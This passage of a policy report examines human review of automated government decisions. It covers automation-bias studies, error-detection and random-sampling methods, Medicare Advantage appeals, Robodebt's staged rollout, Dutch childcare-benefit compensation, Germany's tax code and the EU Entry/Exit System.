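The NDIS may give reviewers even less power. In *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, Weisenberger (2026) reports that the government plans to use an assessment called I-CAN to determine funding for 800,000 people. The NDIS bill that the University of Technology Sydney criticised would have left changes to automated decisions largely to the head of the agency. If 1% of those people requested a change and each request took four hours, the work would occupy about 27 full-time reviewers, so the head would have to delegate the power or use it rarely. CareVision's *Senate inquiry into NDIS reform bill extended following proposed amendments* lists greater transparency about automated decisions among the negotiated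 amendments. This would help people understand a decision, but someone would still need the authority to change it.

### Deference to the computer

A reviewer with the evidence and the legal power may still accept a wrong answer because a computer produced it. Psychologists call this automation bias. The best experiments come from medicine, where researchers can compare each answer with a known diagnosis.

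In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

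People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from a chatbot. Doctors who saw correct recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those who saw errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

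Time pressure may worsen the errors reviewers make when they follow wrong AI advice. In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their accuracy overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The sample was small, so this result is only suggestive.

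Evidence from public administration is more reassuring. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert, but they may not have scrutinised either one well. The civil servants took part shortly after a national scandal over wrongly reclaimed childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually wary of algorithms.

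None of these experiments reproduces an internal review, where the reviewer has a letter from the person explaining what they think went wrong. The letter ought to reduce deference because it points to a possible error. Staff who check decisions before they take effect have no such prompt, so the medical results probably apply more closely to them. An agency could have these staff record their own view before seeing the computer's answer, at least in some cases, but this takes longer than approving a suggestion.

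### Measuring whether review is real

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, and outsiders can often work out its upper limit. If eight officers each have 30 hours a week and together approve 4,800 decisions a week, they can't be spending more than an average of three minutes on each. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process, but nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds. Longer recorded times are less conclusive, because a reviewer may leave a file open while doing something else.

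Comparing reviewers' overturn rates can reveal problems that an average hides, but only if the agency assigns cases at random. Otherwise, a specialist in difficult accounts may rightly overturn more decisions than a colleague. If the team overturns 20% of decisions and each reviewer handles 200 cases, chance alone will usually produce individual rates between about 14% and 26%. A reviewer at 4% is probably applying a different standard or not reading the files. The comparison can't show who is right, so a second reviewer has to decide some of the same cases without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

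*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), a study of American asylum cases, found that Colombians in Miami had an 88% chance of success before one judge and a 5% chance before another in the same building.

Planting errors in reviewers' work measures their skill and attention more directly. The agency takes closed or invented cases, gives them a wrong automated result, and mixes them into reviewers' ordinary work. Airport software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. At four hours per case, the test takes 200 hours of review time. The planted errors should resemble real ones, including subtle ones, and no real person's payment should depend on the outcome.

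Planting errors may also improve attention, because staff who almost never see an error may stop looking for one. In a study by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

An agency with a low overturn rate may reply that its decisions are simply good, and it could be right. Detection rates help to settle the matter. If reviewers rarely overturn correct decisions, then

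share of reviewed decisions that are wrong = overturn rate ÷ detection rate

An overturn rate of 3% can therefore mean very different things:

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Overturn rate | Share of reviewed decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 3% | 6% |
| 10% | 3% | 30% |

An agency that can show a 90% detection rate can answer its critics well about the cases its reviewers see, but it needs random samples to check the rest. The test should also include some correct decisions, because the figure in the middle row falls from 6% to about 4% if reviewers also overturn 1% of correct decisions.

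The agency should count a planted error as caught only if the reviewer could have replaced the result. An experienced Australian assessor might recognise every misclassified client in such a test, but the present rules would require her to leave them all at the level the algorithm set.

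## Errors that nobody appeals

A reviewer who catches every error still corrects only the cases that reach her. A wrong decision reaches her only if the person affected reads the decision letter, suspects a mistake, finds records that prove it and is willing to challenge the decision. Suppose that 90% of the people an agency has wronged read the letter, 60% of those suspect an error, half of those have the records, and 40% of those go ahead with a challenge. Only about 11% of the wrong decisions then reach a reviewer, so the agency has a short queue even though most of its errors stand.

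Missed letters are probably the easiest of these obstacles to document. In the Michigan auditor's sample, 46 of 60 fraud findings concerned people who had never answered the questionnaire. More recently, American states rechecked the eligibility of people on Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes. Economy for Everyone's *AI and Claims & Eligibility Systems* (2026) reports that 25 million people lost coverage, 69% of them for procedural reasons such as an unanswered letter. Nobody had established whether those people were still eligible. Some had surely found other insurance, and short staffing seems to have mattered more than automation.

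When an agency asks about old jobs, people may no longer have the records. A former café worker may have thrown away her payslips, and the café may have closed. Fear is harder to measure, but someone who needs next week's payment for rent has an obvious reason not to quarrel with the agency that makes it. Others start a challenge but give up, as most British disability claimants do after an unsuccessful reconsideration.

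Institutions can add to these obstacles. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 cases of people challenging AI systems and found that the organisations responsible often denied the harm, restricted challenges or delayed. The study includes only cases in which somebody fought back, so it can't show how many people these tactics deter.

The Robodebt Royal Commission received email evidence that staff took people's silence as satisfaction with the process. This inference was especially weak under Robodebt because the department used averaged income when people didn't reply, which made their debts among the least reliable.

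### Refusals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage is the part of Medicare that private insurers run with public money. For some treatments, a doctor must get the insurer's approval, called prior authorisation, before the plan will cover them. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers, which review these appeals internally, fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals.

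That makes roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals. About 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged, and it is tempting to conclude that 80.7% of those were wrong too. But the same figures fit very different error rates. Here are three possibilities for every 1,000 refusals, assuming that an appeal always gives the right answer:

| Wrong refusals | Share of wrong refusals appealed | Share of correct refusals appealed | Appeals | Reversals |
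|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 100% | 2.4% | 115 | 93 |
| 300 | 31% | 3.1% | 115 | 93 |
| 807 | 11.5% | 11.4% | 115 | 93 |

In the top row, everyone with a good case appeals and no errors remain. In the bottom row, people appeal regardless of how good their case is, and 714 errors remain. Appeal statistics alone don't show which of these two situations applies.

The truth probably lies between these rows, since people with a strong case have more reason to appeal and doctors are more likely to help them. However, the people least able to appeal may also have the most complicated circumstances, which a standard process handles worst. If so, unappealed refusals could be wrong more often than appealed ones.

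Some evidence counts against the top row. The share of refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, yet KFF found that over 80% of appeals succeeded in every year. If people had appealed only the strongest cases in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the success rate should have dropped noticeably. The evidence is only suggestive because enrolment grew by half over the period and the mix of treatments may have changed.

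Comparing programmes doesn't produce a usable rule either. In traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorisation for far fewer services, people appealed against 19.6% of ambulance transport refusals in 2022 and won 26.3% of those appeals. For medical equipment, they appealed against only 1.5% of refusals and won 63.9% of the appeals. This pattern would make sense if only people with strong cases appeal. But among Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate (1.6%) and the lowest success rate (51%). Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, so it may refuse different kinds of requests.

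A reversal also doesn't prove that the insurer misjudged the evidence it had. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor later supplied. The patient still waited for treatment, but the remedy in that case is a better request form rather than the better decisions needed when an insurer misreads documents.

Some members of Congress have proposed penalising insurers when too many of their refusals are overturned on appeal. This would give insurers a reason to refuse less often, but they could also avoid the penalty by rejecting more appeals, or by making it so difficult to appeal that nobody tries.

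### Checking decisions at random

An agency can find unchallenged errors by re-examining a random sample of all the adverse decisions it made in a period, whether or not anyone contested them. A computer should pick the cases by random number, because managers may avoid difficult files and a risk score will miss whatever its designers overlooked. The reviewers need the same time, evidence and authority as in an internal review.

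Suppose they re-examine 400 decisions and find 20 errors, a rate of 5%. Another 400 cases would probably give a slightly different number, so the agency should report a range. A common choice is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the error rate in the sample (0.05), n is the number of cases (400), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 3.3% to 7.6%. If the agency repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true error rate.

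The agency can combine the sample with appeal figures to estimate how many errors remain. If it issued 100,000 adverse decisions, about 5,000 were wrong. Suppose people appealed 5,000 of the 100,000 decisions and reviewers rightly overturned 40% of those. That corrected 2,000 errors and left about 3,000, or anywhere from 1,300 to 5,600 given the interval. The agency then has a reason to look for the people affected, and the sample may show where to start. If 15 of the 20 errors in the sample involve casual workers, the agency can recheck decisions on casual workers first.

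The precision of an estimated error rate depends almost entirely on the size of the sample, not the number of decisions. A sample of 400 is nearly as precise for a million decisions as for 20,000, so a large automated programme needs to check only a small share of its decisions. Sampling is less good at finding rare faults. A sample of 400 has only a 2% chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of decisions, but a 67% chance of missing one that affects 0.1%. An agency worried about a small group, such as people with two employers of the same name, should draw a separate sample from that group.

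People who ignored the original letter may well ignore the reviewer too. Leaving them out of the results would bring back the bias that sampling is meant to remove. The reviewer can phone them, write to their employers or check other government records, and the agency should report the cases that remain unresolved. If reviewers find 20 errors in the sample of 400 but can't settle another 40 cases, the sample's error rate could be anything from 5% to 15%.

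Reviewers also miss some errors. If they catch 80% of the errors planted in tests, a measured error rate of 5% implies a true rate of about 6.3%.

### Reviewers for the sample

Sampling adds a term to the staffing formula:

reviewers = (challenges × hours per challenge + sampled cases × hours per sampled case) ÷ (working hours per year × target utilisation)

A sampled case will often take longer than a challenge because the person hasn't sent an explanation or any evidence. The table assumes six hours for each one, with the same 1,400 working hours and 85% utilisation as before:

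| Cases sampled | 95% interval if 5% are wrong | Hours | Reviewers for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2% to 11.2% | 600 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 3.3% to 7.6% | 2,400 | 2.0 |
| 1,600 | 4.0% to 6.2% | 9,600 | 8.1 |

Halving the width of the interval requires reviewing about four times as many cases. For most agencies, 400 cases every quarter would be a sensible start, because a single annual sample could come too late to stop a bad batch of letters. Under the lower Robodebt forecast, quarterly sampling at this level would raise the number of reviewers needed from 53 to 61. A smaller programme could sample less often.

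Those eight extra people are easy to reassign when the queue of challenges grows, since nobody is waiting for the result of a random check. Moving them will shorten the queue a little, but the agency will lose its only measure of the errors that nobody challenges. The plan should therefore list their time separately. The agency also needs some staff in reserve to correct the errors the sample uncovers, which could affect thousands of cases if they share a cause.

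### Germany's tax code

German law requires random checks. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code lets tax authorities use risk-management software to decide which cases need further investigation, provided that officials comprehensively examine a sufficient number of randomly selected cases. Officials must also examine the cases that the software flags and be able to select others themselves. The authorities must regularly check whether the system is achieving its aims.

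When Germany introduced fully automated tax procedures in January 2017, it required officials to examine some randomly selected cases as well as those the software flagged. If officials examined only the flagged cases, they would never learn what the software was missing. Random selection also makes it harder for a taxpayer to be sure of avoiding scrutiny.

The law doesn't define "sufficient". The chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* explains that the authorities keep the technical details of these systems secret, so outsiders would struggle to judge whether a tax office was complying. Some secrecy is justified, since people could use the risk rules to hide income. But publishing the size of the random sample and the error rate would reveal very little.

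The software is mainly meant to catch people who pay too little, but someone wrongly refused a benefit needs a check that looks for mistakes against her. German law requires officials to look for errors in both directions. *Desk audit under German tax procedure law* (2026), a research note for members of parliament by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, describes their duty to consider facts that favour the taxpayer. It also describes a rule that tax offices should skip the usual hearing when they replace a taxpayer's figures with data that an employer or insurer has sent electronically. A taxpayer may therefore discover an employer's mistake only by reading the assessment carefully. A random check could catch some of the mistakes that people overlook.

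A benefits agency could adopt the same duty with a minimum sample size or a maximum width for the interval. Section 88(5) covers only tax, so applying the German rule to benefits is an inference, but the same statistics apply.

### The Dutch compensation operation

Errors become more expensive to correct the longer they go undetected. For years the Dutch tax authority stopped parents' childcare benefits and demanded large repayments, often over small irregularities. It used a risk-scoring algorithm to select some applications for scrutiny, but officials handled the cases and applied very strict rules, so automation was only part of the problem. The state is now trying to find and compensate the parents it harmed.

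By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied to the compensation agency, and it had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the state secretary's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026). About 14,740 of those recognised, or a third, had failed a quick first check and gained recognition only in a fuller assessment, where officials had more time and information and parents could tell their own story. If the agency had relied on the quick check alone, it would have concluded that far fewer people had been harmed.

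Recognised parents receive at least €30,000. They had received about €40,400 on average, or nearly €1.8 billion in total, and the state had also written off about €1.06 billion of their debts to public bodies. Each parent in the fuller assessment has a personal caseworker. If an assessment takes 40 hours, which is a guess, the 60,156 completed by the end of 2025 took about as much work as 2,000 people do in a year.

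The operation has developed a review backlog of its own. Palmen gives these cumulative figures for objections, the Dutch form of internal review, and subtraction gives the number still open:

| End of year | Received | Closed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9,033 | 1,931 | 7,102 |
| 2024 | 14,190 | 5,603 | 8,587 |
| 2025 | 19,903 | 11,200 | 8,703 |

The agency closed about 50% more objections in 2025 than in 2024, but the backlog still grew slightly because 5,713 new ones arrived. At the 2025 rate, clearing the open cases would take nearly 19 months. Of the objections that ended in a formal decision, 37% succeeded at least partly. Almost half of all closed objections ended without a formal decision, often through a settlement.

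According to government answers published by Officiële bekendmakingen in February 2026, the number of objections was in line with the forecast and the agency had adjusted its capacity accordingly. It had also reduced the share of parents who objected to the fuller assessment from 24% to 17%. But an eight-month trial with an outside contractor did not speed up the work, partly because of computer problems and difficulties in handing over cases. This suggests that buying extra capacity late is harder than a staffing formula implies.

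Dutch law lets people claim a penalty payment when an agency misses a deadline, and the compensation agency had paid over €59 million in these penalties by the end of 2025. In June 2026 the Council of State, the highest administrative court in these cases, concluded that the penalties no longer worked as an incentive. A fine can't make an agency decide cases faster if it lacks the staff to decide them. Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026) reports that on 2 December the court found it could not set a realistic deadline for decisions on parents' actual losses, and kept its standard two-week order.

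Those claims cover losses beyond the standard compensation, such as a home or a job. Parents had submitted over 20,000 by June 2026, and the government expected about 26,000. In a July letter to parliament, Palmen (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2026) estimated that the original committee would need another ten to twenty years to clear its queue. The government is moving parents to faster routes, but these are also behind schedule. A foundation that handles most of the claims had planned for 14,000 settlements in 2025 and completed just over 1,300. By September 2026 it was closing about 300 a month and needed at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

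The government wants to offer every eligible parent a final settlement by the end of 2027. In an October letter, published by 1848.nl as *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026), Palmen recalled telling parliament in September that this target was under pressure, partly because objections were being handled slowly. She told members in a debate covered by Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) that a year's delay would cost about €200 million.

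Two or three reviewers could have checked a few hundred stopped benefits each year, but they might not have prevented the scandal. Many parents appealed and lost, because the courts accepted the authority's strict reading of the law until 2019. Reviewers who followed the same reading would have marked those decisions correct. A random check can expose a harsh rule only if reviewers also record outcomes that seem disproportionate, such as a demand to repay a whole year's benefit over one missing receipt, and someone senior reads those records.

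An early check would at least have preserved better evidence. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. Palmen rejected the report as incorrect and incomplete. She wrote that the old administrative records show that the authority sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent replied. She thinks only reassessing every parent completely could settle the question, and she has refused to put them through that.

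## Raising the number of decisions in stages

An agency that starts with a few thousand automated decisions can find many of its errors before they reach everyone, so it has fewer people to compensate and fewer old files to reopen. Robodebt also started small, with a pilot and two intermediate stages, but it went on to calculate debts for more than 400,000 people by an unlawful method.

### How Robodebt grew

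Before 2015, comparing tax and benefit records turned up about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year. The Department of Human Services ranked them by risk, and its officers investigated roughly the 20,000 riskiest. According to Glenn, the department couldn't afford to check the rest by hand. It had kept its matches since 2010-11, and early in 2015 it proposed reviewing all of them.

| Start | Cases | How people responded | If they gave no full answer |
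|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | About 20,000 a year | To an officer | The officer asked the employer, and averaged the tax figure only as a last resort |
| 2015 pilot | 2,600 | To an officer | The officer used the tax data |
| July 2015 | 100,000 | By telephone to an officer | An officer averaged the tax figure |
| July 2016 | About 1,000 | Mainly online | The software averaged the tax figure |
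| September 2016 | 783,000 planned for 2016-17 | Mainly online | The software averaged the tax figure |

The planned volume was 39 times the old one. Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, put the output at about 20,000 letters a week. (Carney counts these as debts, but about one case in five led to no debt.)

The pilot had two phases. In the first, staff at two sites dealt with 1,000 people who had debts for 2010-11. Staff at one site worked out the debt before speaking to the person, and staff at the other did so during the call. The second phase covered 1,600 people from several risk categories and three financial years. Contact-centre staff calculated the simpler debts during the call and passed harder ones to another team. The department was comparing ways for its staff to handle cases, and neither phase tested whether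 people could manage using a website.

Sources differ on when the pilot took place. Glenn places it before the department sought the government's approval. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) dates it to May and June 2015, after a Cabinet committee had approved the measure on 25 March. The later date seems more likely, since the summary draws on a much longer inquiry. Either way, the final report on the pilot is dated 25 August 2015, almost eight weeks after the 100,000-case stage began.

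The government also extended the scheme before the online system was in use. It added two financial years in its 2015 mid-year budget update, about seven months before the first online cases, according to a passage from the Royal Commission's report reproduced by the advocacy group Self-Employed Australia. It added three more a year later. Most of the reviews came after these extensions. The Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission cites 681,292 reviews under the version that began in early 2017.

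### Why the stages did not protect people

The main problem was that the department kept changing the process between stages. Everyone who responded during the 2015-16 stage had spoken to a compliance officer, who could listen to an explanation, judge it and enter the right figures. Glenn thought the project team had failed to see how much this mattered. Once the website replaced the officers, the good results from earlier cases were little help in predicting later ones.

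Other online services were a poor guide too. Australians already used websites to report their fortnightly income to Centrelink and to file tax returns. Meers and colleagues point out that people using those systems provide recent figures, know they should keep records and are usually current customers. Under Robodebt, people were asked for payslips up to six years old, and many of them had left the benefits system and had no reason to keep their address up to date.

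Glenn notes that the 100,000 cases in the 2015-16 stage were generally higher-risk than those that followed, so a larger share of the later discrepancies might not be debts. The pilot had already shown a similar pattern, with staff finding a debt in 76.8% of cases from the targeted risk categories, compared with 69.6% overall. An agency that starts with its strongest cases and works towards its weakest should expect its error rate to rise even if the software stays the same.

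The pilot's sample of 2,600 people was large enough for many purposes. They made 45 appeals, a rate of 1.7% with a 95% interval of about 1.3% to 2.3%, which implies between 10,100 and 18,100 appeals for 783,000 interventions. A pilot four times as large would have halved the width of that range, but it would have had the same faults, because it would still have measured how often people appeal after talking to an officer and stopped counting appeals just as early.

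When the department wrote its report, reviewers had decided only eight of the appeals, and most of their changes corrected small miscalculations. An agency should therefore record how much each review changed the debt, since cutting a debt by A$20 is very different from cancelling it.

About 60% of people in the pilot never responded, far more than the budget had assumed. At full scale that would be around 470,000 people, and any debts the department raised against them would be based on averaged income. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department, but according to an internal email from November 2015, it would not go to her.

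The department also waited only a short time after testing the website. The first online cases began on 11 July 2016, and full automation followed in September. The letters and reminders alone took several weeks, so even someone who challenged a debt immediately was unlikely to have a decision before the number of cases increased.

Scott Britton, one of the officials responsible, told the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that he thought the system wasn't ready because the software was unfinished, the letters didn't work well, and many people couldn't deal with the department online. He said he had resisted a full launch until he went on leave in September, and learned while away that it had gone ahead. This is his own account, given nine years later, but it fits the problems Glenn found.

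The department did not begin to separate complaints about the scheme from other complaints until November 2016. In an internal report that month, it noted a pattern of appeals from the pilot but did not consider it worrying. By then the automated version had been running at full scale for about two months.

### A legal check

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that income averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor consistent with the Social Security Act. This was the scheme's worst fault, and even a perfect test of the website would not have fixed it.

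The Act bases benefits on income in each fortnight. A casual worker might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then get no shifts and claim benefits for the other half, reporting her income correctly throughout. If her employer tells the tax office that she worked there all year, averaging spreads her A$26,000 across the year at A$1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights in which she earned nothing. The software then flags her as having hidden income while on benefits and owing money.

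The department could have known how often this happened, because in 2014 it compared averaged debts with ones that staff had worked out by hand. The two amounts differed in just over 95% of cases. Some of the differences may have been small, but a gate that required the two methods to agree would have stopped the scheme before it sent its first letter. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, also advised that year that averaged debts might not be consistent with the law.

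More reviewers would not have helped, because they would have applied the same rule. Appeals were an unreliable warning too. In June 2016 a tribunal member upheld an averaged debt as reasonable because nobody had produced better figures. That November, before a second hearing, the department's lawyers advised dropping a A$2,495 debt, apparently in the same case. They noted that defending it would cost far more than the debt and that the averaging process might come up at the hearing. A case dropped this way would not appear in the statistics as a loss for the department, so an agency calculating an overturn rate for a stage gate should count settlements in the person's favour as changed decisions.

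Legal reviewers also need the power to stop a launch. On 30 June 2016, a lawyer in the department advised that it could not lawfully add its 10% recovery fee automatically when people failed to respond online. The first online cases went out eleven days later, and the software still added the fee, which was about A$255 on the average pilot debt.

In recommendations 15.1 to 15.3, the Royal Commission called for budget proposals to state whether they need a change in the law, include any legal advice on that point, and state whether the Australian Government Solicitor has reviewed and agreed with the advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since carried out its recommendations on the budget process.

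These rules would have made Robodebt much harder to approve, but they apply when a department asks for money, and an agency can change a process later without a new budget proposal. The document that went to Cabinet in 2015 also left out averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. Lawyers therefore need to examine the process as the programmers built it, using real cases, and repeat the examination whenever a step changes.

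### Designing a stage gate

Glenn recommended evaluating the scheme before expanding it in increments. The conditions below turn that advice into a test an agency can pass or fail. The limits are examples, and the right ones would depend on the programme.

| Condition | Example of a limit | Robodebt before September 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Same process | No safeguard removed and no step automated since the last test | A website replaced the officers |
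| Same case mix | Cases drawn at random from everyone in the next stage | Higher-risk cases came first |
| Time for challenges | At least 80% of expected challenges decided | About two months after the first online cases |
| Contacts | No more than 20% above forecast, with calls answered promptly | The letters had no helpline number |
| Overturn rate | Upper end of the 95% interval below 25% | The pilot report covered eight decided appeals |
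| Weeks of work in hand | Below six, with trained staff ready for the next volume | Glenn mentions no limit |
| Legal check | Written advice on the process as built | No advice on averaging as the scheme used it |

Waiting for challenges takes up the most time in each stage. Suppose people have four weeks to answer a letter, the reminder and decision take another two, challenges arrive over the next twelve, and reviewers need seven weeks to decide the last of them. The agency then has complete results after 25 weeks. To go from 2,600 cases to 783,000 in four equal steps, it would multiply the volume by about 4.2 each time, with stages of roughly 11,000, 45,000 and 188,000 cases in between. Waiting 25 weeks before each of the four increases would take almost two years in total.

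Raising the number of decisions in stages takes time, but the department also took about 16 months to get from the pilot to full automation, and officers were still part of the process for nearly all of that period. An agency can also shorten the later waits. If half the challenges in the first stage arrived within eight weeks of the decision, the agency can double the number that arrive within eight weeks in the next stage to get a reasonable estimate of the total. It can keep issuing decisions at the current volume while it waits.

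The first stage may be too small to test the overturn rate. Suppose 70% of the 2,600 cases lead to an adverse decision and people contest 5% of those. Reviewers get 91 challenges, and if they change 18 of the decisions, the 95% interval for the overturn rate is 13% to 29%, so the agency can't tell whether the rate is under the 25% limit. With 11,000 cases, 385 challenges and the same overturn rate, the interval is 16% to 24%, which is below the limit. Starting with 11,000 cases would give a clear answer sooner, but would expose four times as many people to an untested system. Rechecking a few hundred randomly chosen decisions is a better way to decide whether to move past the first stage, and it also covers people who never appeal.

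A short queue can also be misleading, because it doesn't show whether the agency has enough reviewers for a higher volume. An agency that issues 2,000 adverse decisions a week might receive 100 review requests, each taking four hours. Sixteen reviewers with 30 hours a week for casework can handle these at 83% utilisation, with hardly any backlog. If the agency then issues 8,000 adverse decisions a week and the review rate stays the same, it will receive 400 requests and need 63 reviewers to keep utilisation at 85%. The gate should therefore check both the queue at the present volume and whether there are enough reviewers for the next one.

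Each new group of people needs its own stage. The department had excluded most people it considered vulnerable from the automated system, and planned to include them later with help from staff. Results from everyone else would have been a poor guide to how many vulnerable people would need that help, or for how long.

The decision to expand shouldn't depend on whether one particular official is available. An agency could publish the conditions for expanding before the first stage and let someone outside the project, such as an auditor or the head of the review team, decide whether it has met them. The head of the review team knows the queue best but, if they are a junior manager, might find it hard to refuse a minister. Publishing the conditions helps because outsiders can then ask why the agency expanded without meeting them.

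### Europe's Entry/Exit System

The EU's Entry/Exit System records when visitors from outside the EU cross its external borders, replacing passport stamps with fingerprints and facial images. It also calculates how long each visitor may stay and lists those who overstay. The original law required every border post to start using the system at the same time. *Regulation (EU) 2025/1534* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2025) replaced that requirement with a gradual start over 180 days, because a simultaneous launch would have put both the system and the flow of passengers at risk.

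| Deadline | Minimum share of crossings to register | Border posts using biometrics |
|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 10% | Optional |
| Day 90 | 35% | At least half |
| Day 150 | 50% | All |
| Day 170 | All | All |

According to TTG's *European ministers agree phased approach to new biometric border rules*, the European Commission first proposed 10% on day one and 50% by day 90. Members of the European Parliament wanted lower early targets, and the final law adopted their figures for both steps. eucrim's *Gradual Roll-out of Entry/Exit System Started* says the rollout started on 12 October 2025, so the 180 days ended in April 2026. The system had recorded more than 52 million entries and exits by the time it was fully operational, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission welcomes the fully operational Entry/Exit System*.

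These targets are almost the reverse of a stage gate. They set the least a country must register by each date, and volume has to rise whether or not the previous step went well. Countries had to report every month, but the reports were meant to identify what was keeping them from the targets. (They could suspend the system temporarily at a congested border post.)

The law protected travellers during the gradual start. Border guards kept stamping passports, and national authorities had to ignore the automatic list of overstayers and the automatic calculation of remaining days. Authorities also could not decide against someone solely because the system had no record of an entry or exit. Someone with neither a stamp nor a record could still be presumed to be there illegally, but could rebut this with evidence such as a plane ticket.

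So the system could make millions of incomplete records without automatically turning them into accusations. A benefits agency could apply this idea by running its software on real cases while staff continue to decide them, then comparing the results. The 2014 comparison of averaged and manual debts was a small version of this test. It is a cheap way to find wrong calculations and should probably come before any live stage. The agency would still need a small live stage to learn how many people will telephone or appeal, because nobody gets a letter from the software during the test.

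### Universal Credit and Child Benefit

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has introduced Universal Credit in stages since 2013. The benefit merges six older ones into one monthly payment, which most people claim and manage online. The department began in part of Greater Manchester with the simplest claims, mostly from single unemployed people without children. Starting with these claims was a sensible way to test the software, but it gave the department little idea of how families, disabled people or the self-employed would fare. In *Rolling out Universal Credit* (2018), the National Audit Office found that about a quarter of new claims in 2017 were not paid in full and on time.

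The later transfer of existing claimants to the new benefit had a legal limit. Regulations made in 2019 allowed the department to issue migration notices only until 10,000 awards had resulted from them. The pandemic interrupted the pilot in 2020, and the department resumed in May 2022 with notices to 500 people. That July the government abolished the limit, when the number of awards was still far below it. A government can therefore limit volume by law, which is stronger than a promise in a project plan. But this limit would have protected claimants better if ministers had been able to lift it only after publishing the pilot's results.

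In 2025, HMRC began the full rollout of its check on Child Benefit claimants without the early payroll check that staff had carried out in the trial. Under the "same process" condition, HMRC would have had to delay the rollout until it had trained enough staff to do the payroll check or found a simpler one.

HMRC also increased the number of enquiries before most of the first replies were due. A parent whose enquiry began in the week of 8 September had until about the second week of October to reply. By 6 October HMRC had 8,668 open enquiries, and it opened another 14,606 over the next four weeks, about 60% of the total. If it had kept to a few hundred enquiries until the first month's replies had arrived, staff would probably have noticed how many of these parents had never left the country for good.

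### The cost of waiting

Holding back an automated system can also hurt people. Suppose an agency takes ten weeks to decide a claim by hand and software can approve most claims in a day. If the agency delays the software by 25 weeks while approving 4,000 people a week, 100,000 people each wait about ten weeks longer for money they are entitled to. Some of them will borrow at high interest or miss rent.

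Universal Credit is an example of this problem. In *Completing the move to Universal Credit* (2022), the Department for Work and Pensions estimated that 1.4 million of the 2.6 million households still on the older benefits would be entitled to more on the new one. A slow rollout kept many of them on the lower amount, but a faster one would have cut off more people, because the department ended the old benefits of households that didn't claim Universal Credit after a migration notice. Many households that stood to gain could have moved voluntarily, but they had to know they would gain.

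For new claims, an agency can avoid most of this conflict by letting the software approve claims straight away and applying the stage gates only to refusals and reductions. If the agency receives 10,000 claims a week and the software can approve 7,000, staff decide only the other 3,000. At an hour per claim, their work falls from 10,000 hours a week to 3,000, so people with difficult claims should get an answer sooner too.

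The agency would still need to test approvals. The software might approve someone for less than they are due, which is an adverse decision even though the claim was approved. It might also pay too much, leaving the person in debt when the agency tried to recover the money. Random checks of approvals would catch both errors, and the agency could start with claims where the amount is fixed or easy to verify.

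When automation finds debts, waiting mainly costs the government money. Extrapolating Robodebt's pilot to a full year gives 545,000 debts worth about A$1.4 billion. If every debt had been correct, collecting them all six months later would have cost about A$28 million at 4% interest. The actual cost would have been lower, because in 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

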